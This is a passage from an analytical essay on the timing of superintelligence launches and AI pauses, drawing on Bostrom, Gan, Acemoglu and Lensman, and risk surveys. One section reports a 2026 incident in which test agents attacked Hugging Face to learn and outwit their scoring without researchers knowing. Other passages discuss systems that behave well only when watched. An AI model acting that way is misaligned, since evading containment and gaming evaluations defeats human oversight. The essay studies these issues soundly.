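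A better life after success favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, it would still be worth waiting 3.6 years in this example, because a failed launch would forfeit it.

The last row accounts for caution. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them. He therefore makes additional years count for less, using estimates from health economics. With his middle setting, a person would refuse that coin flip but accept one in which heads multiplied the discounted value of their remaining life by about 2.6. That still seems rather bold. The estimates presumably come from questions about lives of ordinary length, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value a thousand extra years.

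The best length of time to wait depends much less on the assumptions than the highest risk worth accepting does. Someone who cites 97 percent as that risk is using the figure most sensitive to the assumptions, and a modest discount rate cuts it by more than half.

### Pausing once the AI exists

In the model so far, developers could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom's fuller version separates the years before developers can build AGI from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely.

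He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for the first weeks or months, then 25 percent for about a year, 5 or 10 percent for several years, and finally 2 percent. With these rates, the best pause after AGI usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

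If the planner can also speed up the research that leads to AGI, doing so is often best because it brings the productive stage sooner. In one example, AGI would arrive in five years by default, but the best plan speeds up development and launches after 1.3 years. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The slogan depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than demonstrates. Researchers plausibly learn more from a real system than from its weaker predecessors, but they might also find it hard to test because it behaves differently when it detects that it is being watched. If the burst were small, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

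Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence would also change the answer, but he gives no probability that they will arrive. He has told critics that technical progress on longevity has been slow so far. That is fair, but he models eight schedules of safety progress in the paper and could also have modelled a few for medical progress.

### How a pause could do harm

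Bostrom warns that even a delay of the right length could do harm if governments carried it out badly. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Badly designed rules could produce "safety theater", which slows useful applications without reducing the danger. If a ban exempted national security, development might move into military programmes with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. A brief moratorium could become permanent, and enforcing it might require a dangerous amount of state power.

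He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so the list cannot show that a pause would do harm on balance. Some of the items are also arguments about design. A short pause with a fixed end date is unlikely to become a permanent ban, for example. Bostrom himself compares three kinds of pause:

- **A leading company uses up its lead.** It stops to take extra precautions while it is still ahead. He likes this best, since it needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up, but he notes that the leaders are only a few months apart.
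- **A government imposes a moratorium.** This can last longer, but it brings more risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. He thinks it more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a political movement against AI than if officials adopt it for practical reasons.
- **Countries agree on a prohibition.** Tight enforcement would prevent development from moving elsewhere, but it would also leave nowhere for AI to continue if the ban outlived its purpose. He is more hopeful about short, verified suspensions of large training runs.

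He also allows that a failed campaign for a pause might do some good by attracting money to safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

### The people the calculation leaves out

Critics objected that Bostrom's choice of ethical view largely determines his answer. If only living people count, and only AI can give them centuries of life, then large gambles will look attractive. One critic imagined everyone in the world becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until death. Under a strict person-affecting view that counts only welfare, nothing is wrong with this, though almost any politician would call it a catastrophe.

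Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view as his overall position. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixed view, and that working out what each part implies is normal in philosophy. He also argued that governments act more as if only their living citizens mattered than as if all future people mattered equally, since they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the present population. That is probably true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any.

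Even a limited concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait. In the simplest version of the 50 percent example, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 percent to about 6 percent. But about 39 percent of the people alive today would die before the launch, compared with 21 percent under the shorter wait.

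Some people defend the person-affecting view outright, arguing that if every potential person counts fully, the eight billion people alive now count for almost nothing by comparison, and a planner could justify almost any sacrifice of them. They also deny that the view is selfish, because someone can devote their life to helping others and still doubt that creating additional happy people helps anyone. One defender who wants AI to speed up admitted that his case depends largely on the risk being low, so the ethical view alone doesn't support it.

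A person-affecting view can also count what living people want, including the survival of humanity. Bostrom discusses people's concern for their relatives but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. This leaves out the concern many people have for generations not yet born.

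### Long life, consent and unequal gains

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström doubts that people value long life as the model assumes. He thinks that if the average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He considers it paternalistic to override that reaction by claiming that people are confused about their own interests.

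Bostrom considers the idea that life is like a cup that is full at about 70, so that further years add little, and finds that this would make the best launch date much later. He rejects the idea because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but not that they would risk the years they have for the chance of many more. Their reluctance to give up more than a month suggests they might not.

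Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom does not discuss consent in the paper, and his own comparison with surgery makes the omission more obvious, because a surgeon who thinks an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's permission.

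Consent is harder to apply here than in a hospital, because one decision covers everyone. A majority vote would impose either the risk of launching on the minority or the delay on people who are dying now. A vote would still show whether people's preferences resemble the ones in the model. Häggström worried that Amodei would read Bostrom's paper as encouragement to press ahead, though by September 2026 Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

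Another objection is that Bostrom's simplest model, like Jones's planner, considers only averages, so it treats a given chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of that share of people. It would therefore justify a launch that was certain to kill almost 97 percent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous.

Bostrom answered that he meant the simple model only to show what happens to life expectancy, not to claim that such a risk was acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. The first point is fair, but the second is less convincing when a developer knows that a launch has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, since launching is something the developer does.

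The benefits might also go to only a few people. Suppose a successful launch gave 1,400 years to 3 percent of humanity and no extra years to everyone else. Average life expectancy after success would still be about 81 years, so launching would beat never launching at any risk up to about 50 percent, even though 97 people in 100 would face that risk for no gain. Bostrom largely leaves out the question of who would benefit. The model also treats every failure as death, which leaves out futures in which a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else.

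### What a month of pause is worth

Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause late depends partly on the assumption in his main models that AI can cause a catastrophe only when developers launch it. In those models, holding back a finished system carries no risk from the system itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) assumes instead that a powerful model is dangerous whenever a laboratory is running it. The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere support that assumption to some extent, because they happened during tests.

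Gan models a "takeoff" that starts with an AI able to automate all software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. His main numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Progress is slow at first and then very fast, so three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

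Safety research produces knowledge that protects every later model. In the basic scenario, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all the danger still to come. A month's pause therefore has a benefit and a cost:

value of a month = share of danger removed × danger still ahead − danger of running the current model for another month

A one-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points, because almost all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly harmless. Pauses become less valuable later, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and the current model is much more dangerous to keep running.

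It becomes negative at month 15.9 if safety research continues at its usual level. This happens at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its other research computers to safety work during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it uses all its computers to serve customers, so that safety knowledge grows at half the usual speed.

These dates depend on Gan's assumptions that the laboratory resumes at the same pace after a pause, that safety research is equally productive throughout, and that lessons from weak models apply fully to strong ones. He tests the last two. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half the early knowledge loses its value along the way, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, from 30 percent to 27.

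He also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, because an expert AI that is still under control might help align its successors. If the danger continued afterwards, late safety research would have much more risk left to reduce, so a late delay could be worthwhile.

The model cannot show that pausing works, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose that drop to match the AI Futures Project's judgment about a regime of outside safety assessments. If researchers learned nothing, a pause in this version of the model would only add danger. The overall level of risk matters less for the timing. If the danger were half as large at every stage, the benefit and the harm of a pause would both halve, and the turning points would not move.

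Gan's result only partly conflicts with Bostrom's. Month zero in Gan's model is the arrival of an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work, so a pause that is early in his takeoff could still be late in Bostrom's timeline. The model doesn't cover pauses before that point, so it doesn't support the claim that stopping today would be better still. The two disagree about the final stage, when a laboratory has a very capable system and is deciding whether to hold it back. If the system can do harm while researchers study it, a long pause at that stage could be the most dangerous kind.

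## How large the risk is, once some risk is admitted

Jones made up his probabilities of catastrophe, Bostrom tried a range of them, and Gan took his from a group of forecasters. Someone who denies the risk can ignore these numbers, but they matter to someone who admits a risk and argues that precaution costs more, because the result of that comparison can change between a 5 percent risk and a 10 percent risk.

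If AI would otherwise end all deaths, a one-year delay to frontier AI has to cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk there is, the delay saves lives on balance only when the risk is above 7.5 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, it removes half a point and loses lives on balance, while at 10 percent it removes a full point and saves them. Jones's model is even more sensitive to the size of the risk. Its planner chooses 40 years of AI when the annual risk is 1 percent and none when it is 2 percent.

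The case for cheap measures depends much less on the size of the risk. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for very similar policies. That holds for a reporting duty, which could easily be worth its cost at either figure, but not for a ten-year moratorium. On the same assumptions, a moratorium could never break even at 2 percent, but would at 17 percent if it eliminated a little under half of the risk.

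### What researchers and forecasters estimate

The most quoted figures come from the research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. It asks them how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this question in 2023. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

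AI Impacts published its latest survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 percent. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. Nobody knows whether those who didn't reply worry more or less. AI Impacts thinks its sample under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

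The question has no end date and combines extinction with disempowerment, so the 10 percent is not an estimate of the chance of extinction alone. Respondents also don't agree on a policy. About half put the risk at 10 percent or more, but 34 percent would feel most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34 percent if it developed more slowly.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 percent. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

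*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the May and June 2026 results from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs regularly. Panelists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

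| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5 percent |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | The same | Median 10 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | Median 0.38 percent |
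| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills over 10 percent of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2 percent (slow progress) or 10 percent (rapid) |

Estimates of the risk depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Harvard, 2026) reports a median answer of between 40 and 60 percent when people who had come to a talk on the subject were asked almost the same question as AI Impacts used. Estimates in newspapers have a similar problem, since they come from people who chose to speak. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures.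 Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging the three would be meaningless because they are predictions about different things.

Even agreement among estimates can mislead. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their answers clustered around 10 percent far more tightly than the researchers' had. He thinks the models were probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys.

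Using any of these forecasts as p₀, the risk without a precaution, is also a problem because forecasters take into account the precautions they think are likely. Experts on the 2026 panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who cites their 2 percent as a reason not to restrict anything may be citing a figure that is low partly because the experts factored in the chance of such restrictions.

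An MIT study comes closer to the comparison the inequality requires, because it estimated the same risks with and without countermeasures. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 specialists rated 24 kinds of risk. They thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10 percent likely to have catastrophic results on current trends, but only five were with cost-effective safeguards. The specialists work on AI harms and some nominated themselves, so they may overrate both the danger and the remedies. The study's threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction. It includes a loss of 100 billion dollars; by comparison, Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars of cybercrime losses in 2025.

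### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked yet, but some of the same people also made forecasts of AI progress that now can be. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

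In successive AI Impacts surveys, researchers have given earlier dates by which they see a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The latest survey also asked when AI could automate every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the answer was 2098, 56 years later.

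People who underestimate the speed of AI progress don't necessarily underestimate the danger, but the 2026 panel does connect the two. Its median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Ignoring the cases in between, someone who accepts those figures and thinks rapid progress 20 percent likely should put the risk at 3.6 percent. If they think it 60 percent likely, the risk is 6.8 percent. Past underestimates of progress are therefore some reason to think the lowest risk estimates are too low. Superforecasters aren't dismissive about AI in general, though. Their median probability for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050 was 70 percent, higher than the experts' 62.

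### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that nobody should base policy on such probabilities. They considered three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer counts past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count, and no other events are similar enough to use instead. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The remaining method is personal judgment, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number.

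Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust an estimate of a rare disaster. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.01 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent. The disaster almost certainly won't happen, so the forecaster will score nearly as well as someone who got it right. Exposing the hundredfold error would take a very large number of such forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes its citizens better reasons than such forecasts before it limits their freedom. They recommend policies that would be worth having across a wide range of estimates.

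Much of the evidence above supports them, particularly the 56-year gap and the eightfold difference between experts and superforecasters. But unreliable estimates aren't necessarily too high, and the forecasts of AI progress that missed were too low. The argument also applies to the benefits of AI, since a guess about how many cures a moratorium would postpone is no more reliable than a guess about catastrophe.

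The philosopher Huw Price gives the usual reply in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), arguing that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is one of the options. On the figures used earlier, even without stating a number, an official who turns down the one-year delay is acting as if the risk were below 7.5 percent, or as if the delay would remove less than a tenth of it. An official who imposes the delay is assuming the opposite.

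Price's example is the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, and its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Nobody had a long record of launches to go on, but the engineers' rough estimate was much closer, as the programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. However, the engineers knew the machine in detail, and nobody understands a future superintelligence that well.

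Narayanan and Kapoor could grant that every decision implies some estimate of the risk and still prefer measures that don't depend on getting that estimate right. This seems correct for audits and incident reports. But a long moratorium looks absurd if the risk is 0.38 percent and may look essential if it is 50 percent, so whoever decides on one has to judge which end of the range is nearer the truth. Who should have to supply the estimate is a separate question about the burden of argument.

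### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Laboratories may invent things quickly, but businesses, hospitals and governments take decades to reorganise around them. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They take accidents, misuse, arms races and concentrated power seriously, but regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence as speculative. They argue that a system that misread its instructions badly enough to cause one would fail at lesser tasks first, and nobody would then put it in charge of anything important.

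"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, as Wildavsky did. It recommends stronger defences against attacks, such as more secure software and screening of people who order dangerous biological material, along with incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It opposes restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies, because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a handful of systems, so that one failure could do more damage. If AI is a normal technology, restriction could therefore make people less safe as well as poorer, which is a stronger claim than the usual argument about cost.

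The position depends on failures staying small enough to recover from, which is one of the points experts disagree on. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people will be able to recover from failures. Evidence could in principle narrow that disagreement.

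### What the 2026 break-ins show

Some evidence about the size of the risk came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found that about 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know this was happening.

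The attack is strong evidence that current agents can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to. Safety researchers had long predicted that a system might pursue its assigned goal, here a good score, by means its makers would have forbidden. The attack also counts against Etzioni's comparison of AI with a calculator. But as far as the summary of the investigation shows, the agents were not trying to survive, gain lasting power or hurt anyone. People also found out and intervened. Extinction would require systems that can also do enormous physical harm and that nobody can stop.

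The attack partly fits the normal-technology view, because a limited failure came first and people could respond to it. But under that view, such failures would also keep a system out of important work, and companies continued to deploy agents widely.

How far such break-ins should move an estimate of the risk depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If someone thought the risk was 5 percent and believes the break-ins are twice as likely in the first world, their estimate should rise to about 9.5 percent, enough to reverse the verdict on the one-year delay. If they think badly secured tests would produce break-ins either way, their estimate should not change. Nobody knows the right ratio, and each side chose one that supported its position.

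People worried about extinction treated the attack as confirmation. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was partly what "AI doomers" had long feared. In September the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

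Sceptics said no one had yet shown how hacking would lead to extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that scientific claims must be falsifiable. One suggested route is a deadly virus. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing one, since people already ask AI which experiments to run. That would explain who does the laboratory work but not why it would succeed, and Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks it more likely to fail. He compared making such a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole.

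The break-ins do not seem to have changed researchers' opinions much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40 percent of the 103 researchers Cybernews polled in early October 2026 wanted the most advanced AI slowed down. That is not far above the 34 percent who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, though the Cybernews poll was small and the questions differed.

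### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

If people multiply the size of a harm by its probability, a large enough harm can outweigh anything, however unlikely it is. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. A stranger with no weapon demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to torture more people than you can count. You are nearly certain he is lying, but he can always raise the number of victims until, by this calculation, you should hand over the wallet. Opponents of precaution worry that arguments from extinction work the same way and could justify any restriction.

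Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is true of every estimate in the table, including the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260. But the mugger could also claim that his threat is 10 percent likely, so the reply works only if the estimates deserve some credence, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Price accepts that any practical response must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm.

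A 5 percent risk is not tiny, but the part of it that one modest law removes may well be, so the worry about tiny probabilities can return. Counting only people now alive limits what such a reduction is worth. At 10 million dollars a life, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth about 83,000 dollars, less than the cost of employing one compliance officer. If we also count the trillions of people who might live later, almost any reduction in the risk, however small, is worth almost any price. Pascal's mugging remains a serious objection to counting that way.

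## Harms that cannot be undone, on both sides

Nobody knows whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is nearer 0.4 percent or 50 percent, but people may know more in a year. If a decision can't be reversed, the prospect of learning more is a reason to put it off. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about developing wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. People who leave the land alone can still build if they later find that few people value it, but people who build can't undo it if they later wish they had kept the land wild. Preserving the land is therefore worth more than the benefits people currently expect from it. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached much the same result that year.

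Economists call this extra worth option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if people are uncertain, can't undo the commitment and have a real chance of learning something while they wait. Even someone who doesn't mind risk should take it into account. But according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from Resources for the Future, the argument fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption now for more later.

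### A worked example

Suppose launching an AI system would gain 100 if it is safe and lose 1,000 if it is not, and there is a 5 percent chance that it is not. Launching now is worth 45 on average (95 percent of 100, minus 5 percent of 1,000). Waiting a year would cut the gain to 95. If the developers learned during that year whether the system was safe, they would launch it only if it was, and waiting would be worth about 90. If they learned nothing, launching would carry the same risk for a smaller gain, and waiting would be worth about 40.

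Real tests would probably catch some dangerous systems and miss others. If they never fail a safe system, waiting pays when

share of dangerous systems caught × chance of danger × loss > chance of safety × gain lost by waiting

The average loss from danger is 50, and the average loss from waiting is 4.75 (95 percent of 5). Waiting therefore reduces the overall average loss once tests catch about a tenth of dangerous systems.

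That threshold is low, but it depends on the numbers. If a year's wait cut the gain to 80, tests would have to catch 38 percent of dangerous systems. If the chance of danger were below about 0.5 percent, even perfect tests would not be worth a year's wait. But the loss in this example is only ten times the gain, and someone who thinks extinction is much worse than that would accept much weaker tests.

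Tests can also reject safe systems. This does little harm if the developers can test again and launch a year later, but a lot if they never launch. The table shows how many safe systems the tests could permanently block before launching now became the better choice.

| Share of dangerous systems caught | Value of waiting a year, with no false alarms | Share of safe systems that tests could stop for good |
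|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | Waiting doesn't pay anyway |
| 20 percent | 50 | 6 percent |
| 50 percent | 65 | 22 percent |
| All | 90 | 50 percent |

Waiting is valuable mostly because the loss cannot be undone. If people could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 100, launching now would be worth 90, about the same as waiting for perfect tests.

The example also shows when to stop waiting. If each year of testing caught half of the dangerous systems that earlier testing had missed, a second and third year would be worth the delay. A fourth would not, because the chance of danger would have fallen to about 0.7 percent. Someone who uses option value to defend an indefinite pause has to explain what people would still be learning in its tenth year.

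### Slower adoption, and learning by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the use of AI across an economy. In their model, each industry can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology might turn out to have many harmful uses, and some industries would then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop pupils using chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

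In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that such a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using AI then cannot stop using it. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is still coming, to about 8 percent after 20 years, so more industries can safely adopt AI. The best plan starts with the industries where AI would do the least damage and takes about 40 years to reach all industries.

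That assumes AI raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, the best plan takes almost 60 years. The more useful technology spreads more slowly partly because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the total, so a few years' delay matters less. The result holds only where a disaster would do more damage than the technology's entire output. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

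Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the industries where it could do most harm until the risk has fallen. This supports a gradual rollout rather than a halt to training new models. Their calculation includes output but not lives. Over 40 years, many people would die whom medical AI might have saved, so if medical uses were fairly safe, hospitals should be among the first to adopt it.

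Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had made a similar assumption. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information about the future arrives whether or not anyone develops the land.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on this assumption. If people discover harms only by using AI, and can stop using it if it proves harmful, faster adoption has the extra benefit of revealing harms sooner. For example, a technology might bring a benefit of 1 in each of two years and, if it is harmful, also do damage of 10 in each year. If people would learn nothing from using it, they should refuse it when the chance of harm is above 10 percent. If a year's use would show whether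 it is harmful, they should accept a chance of up to 18 percent.

Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, learning by use pushes people towards a limited trial. Those who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere hold back a little, while some of those who would have refused it adopt a little to learn. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* likewise recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit them.

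Gans writes mainly about harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and he notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern future systems. For ordinary harms, his assumption seems closer to the truth than Acemoglu and Lensman's, since laboratory tests can't show how students will behave after five years of using a chatbot. For extinction, though, evidence is useful only if it comes before the catastrophe, and tests can provide some of it, as the 2026 break-ins showed.

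### Launching by rule instead of by date

Someone who expects to learn from tests should not fix a launch date in advance. Most of Bostrom's models produce a best launch date, but he makes this point with one that includes safety tests. In that model, the risk of catastrophe when AGI first exists is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers then make the system safer and run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 50 percent risk fails half of its tests, and one with a 5 percent risk fails one in twenty.

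Developers can still learn a lot from these crude tests. Before any test, the average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 percent. Without counting safety improvements between tests, one pass lowers it to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80 percent. A second pass lowers it only to about 12 percent, because the tests can hardly distinguish a fairly safe system from a very safe one.

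The best plan is therefore a rule for what to do after each test result. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's cases, the expected delay is short, and a system that wasn't very risky to begin with usually launches within a year or two. The tests improve the outcome only slightly, which he says is partly because he made them infrequent and insensitive.

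Bostrom assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. That assumption would be wrong for a system that could recognise a test and behave well during it, and the most capable systems are the most likely to do this. A run of passes could then make people more confident in dangerous systems.

He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. OpenAI acted on test results when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The law Amodei proposes would let regulators compel such a response.

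### What a delay can make permanent

Waiting also does irreversible harm. Druzin and colleagues argue that governments should not postpone prevention where the delay may have irreversible consequences, but when prevention delays a cure, the death of a patient who needed it is irreversible too. The gain of 95 in the worked example is an average, so it could mean that one person in twenty dies during the year and gains nothing from the option of launching later.

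A death during a delay is as final for the person who dies as a death in an extinction, so it would be wrong to treat the lives lost to waiting as a temporary harm. But other people survive a delay, and a government that realises it has waited too long can end it and prevent further deaths. An extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake, and it would also kill the patients who were waiting for a cure.

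Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. So far, AI rules have been fairly easy to reverse. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order less than 15 months after it was issued, and the European Union postponed its high-risk rules before most companies had to follow them. But both were new, and an old rule has more defenders, such as auditors whose jobs depend on it and large companies that have already paid to comply and don't want cheaper competitors. Legislators can reduce this danger by making a rule expire unless they vote to renew it, though a useful rule might then lapse because the legislature was deadlocked.

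Companies cannot recover the money they spend complying with a bad rule. The OECD uses fishing fleets as an example of investments that are similarly hard to reverse, since a fleet is a sunk cost once there are no fish. The businesses and products the rule prevented are a larger loss. People could still develop most of them later, so the loss is mainly a delay, but it falls on people who need them now and on founders who have moved on.

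A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom gives two ways this might happen. First, the people deciding whether to launch AI might procrastinate, putting off the launch each time the date came, like a swimmer who keeps balking at cold water. Second, they might keep delaying even if their preferences were consistent. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, waiting a few more decades will always suit them, and by the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same interests will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one company or an international body controlled the timing.

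In the worked example, a pause that never ended would be worth zero, since people would get neither the gain nor the loss. With perfect tests, waiting a year would still be better than launching now unless the chance of the pause becoming permanent was above 50 percent. That threshold would fall to 31 percent if the tests caught half of the dangerous systems, and to 10 percent if they caught a fifth. So the risk that a pause becomes permanent is a serious objection if little safety work happens during the pause, but a weak one if the pause is short and the tests are good.

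However, nothing would physically stop a later generation from ending such a pause, so "permanent" here usually means "very long". That distinction matters a great deal for humanity's long-term future but much less for people alive now, since someone with 40 years left to live would not see the end of a 50-year ban.

### The powers a pause would need

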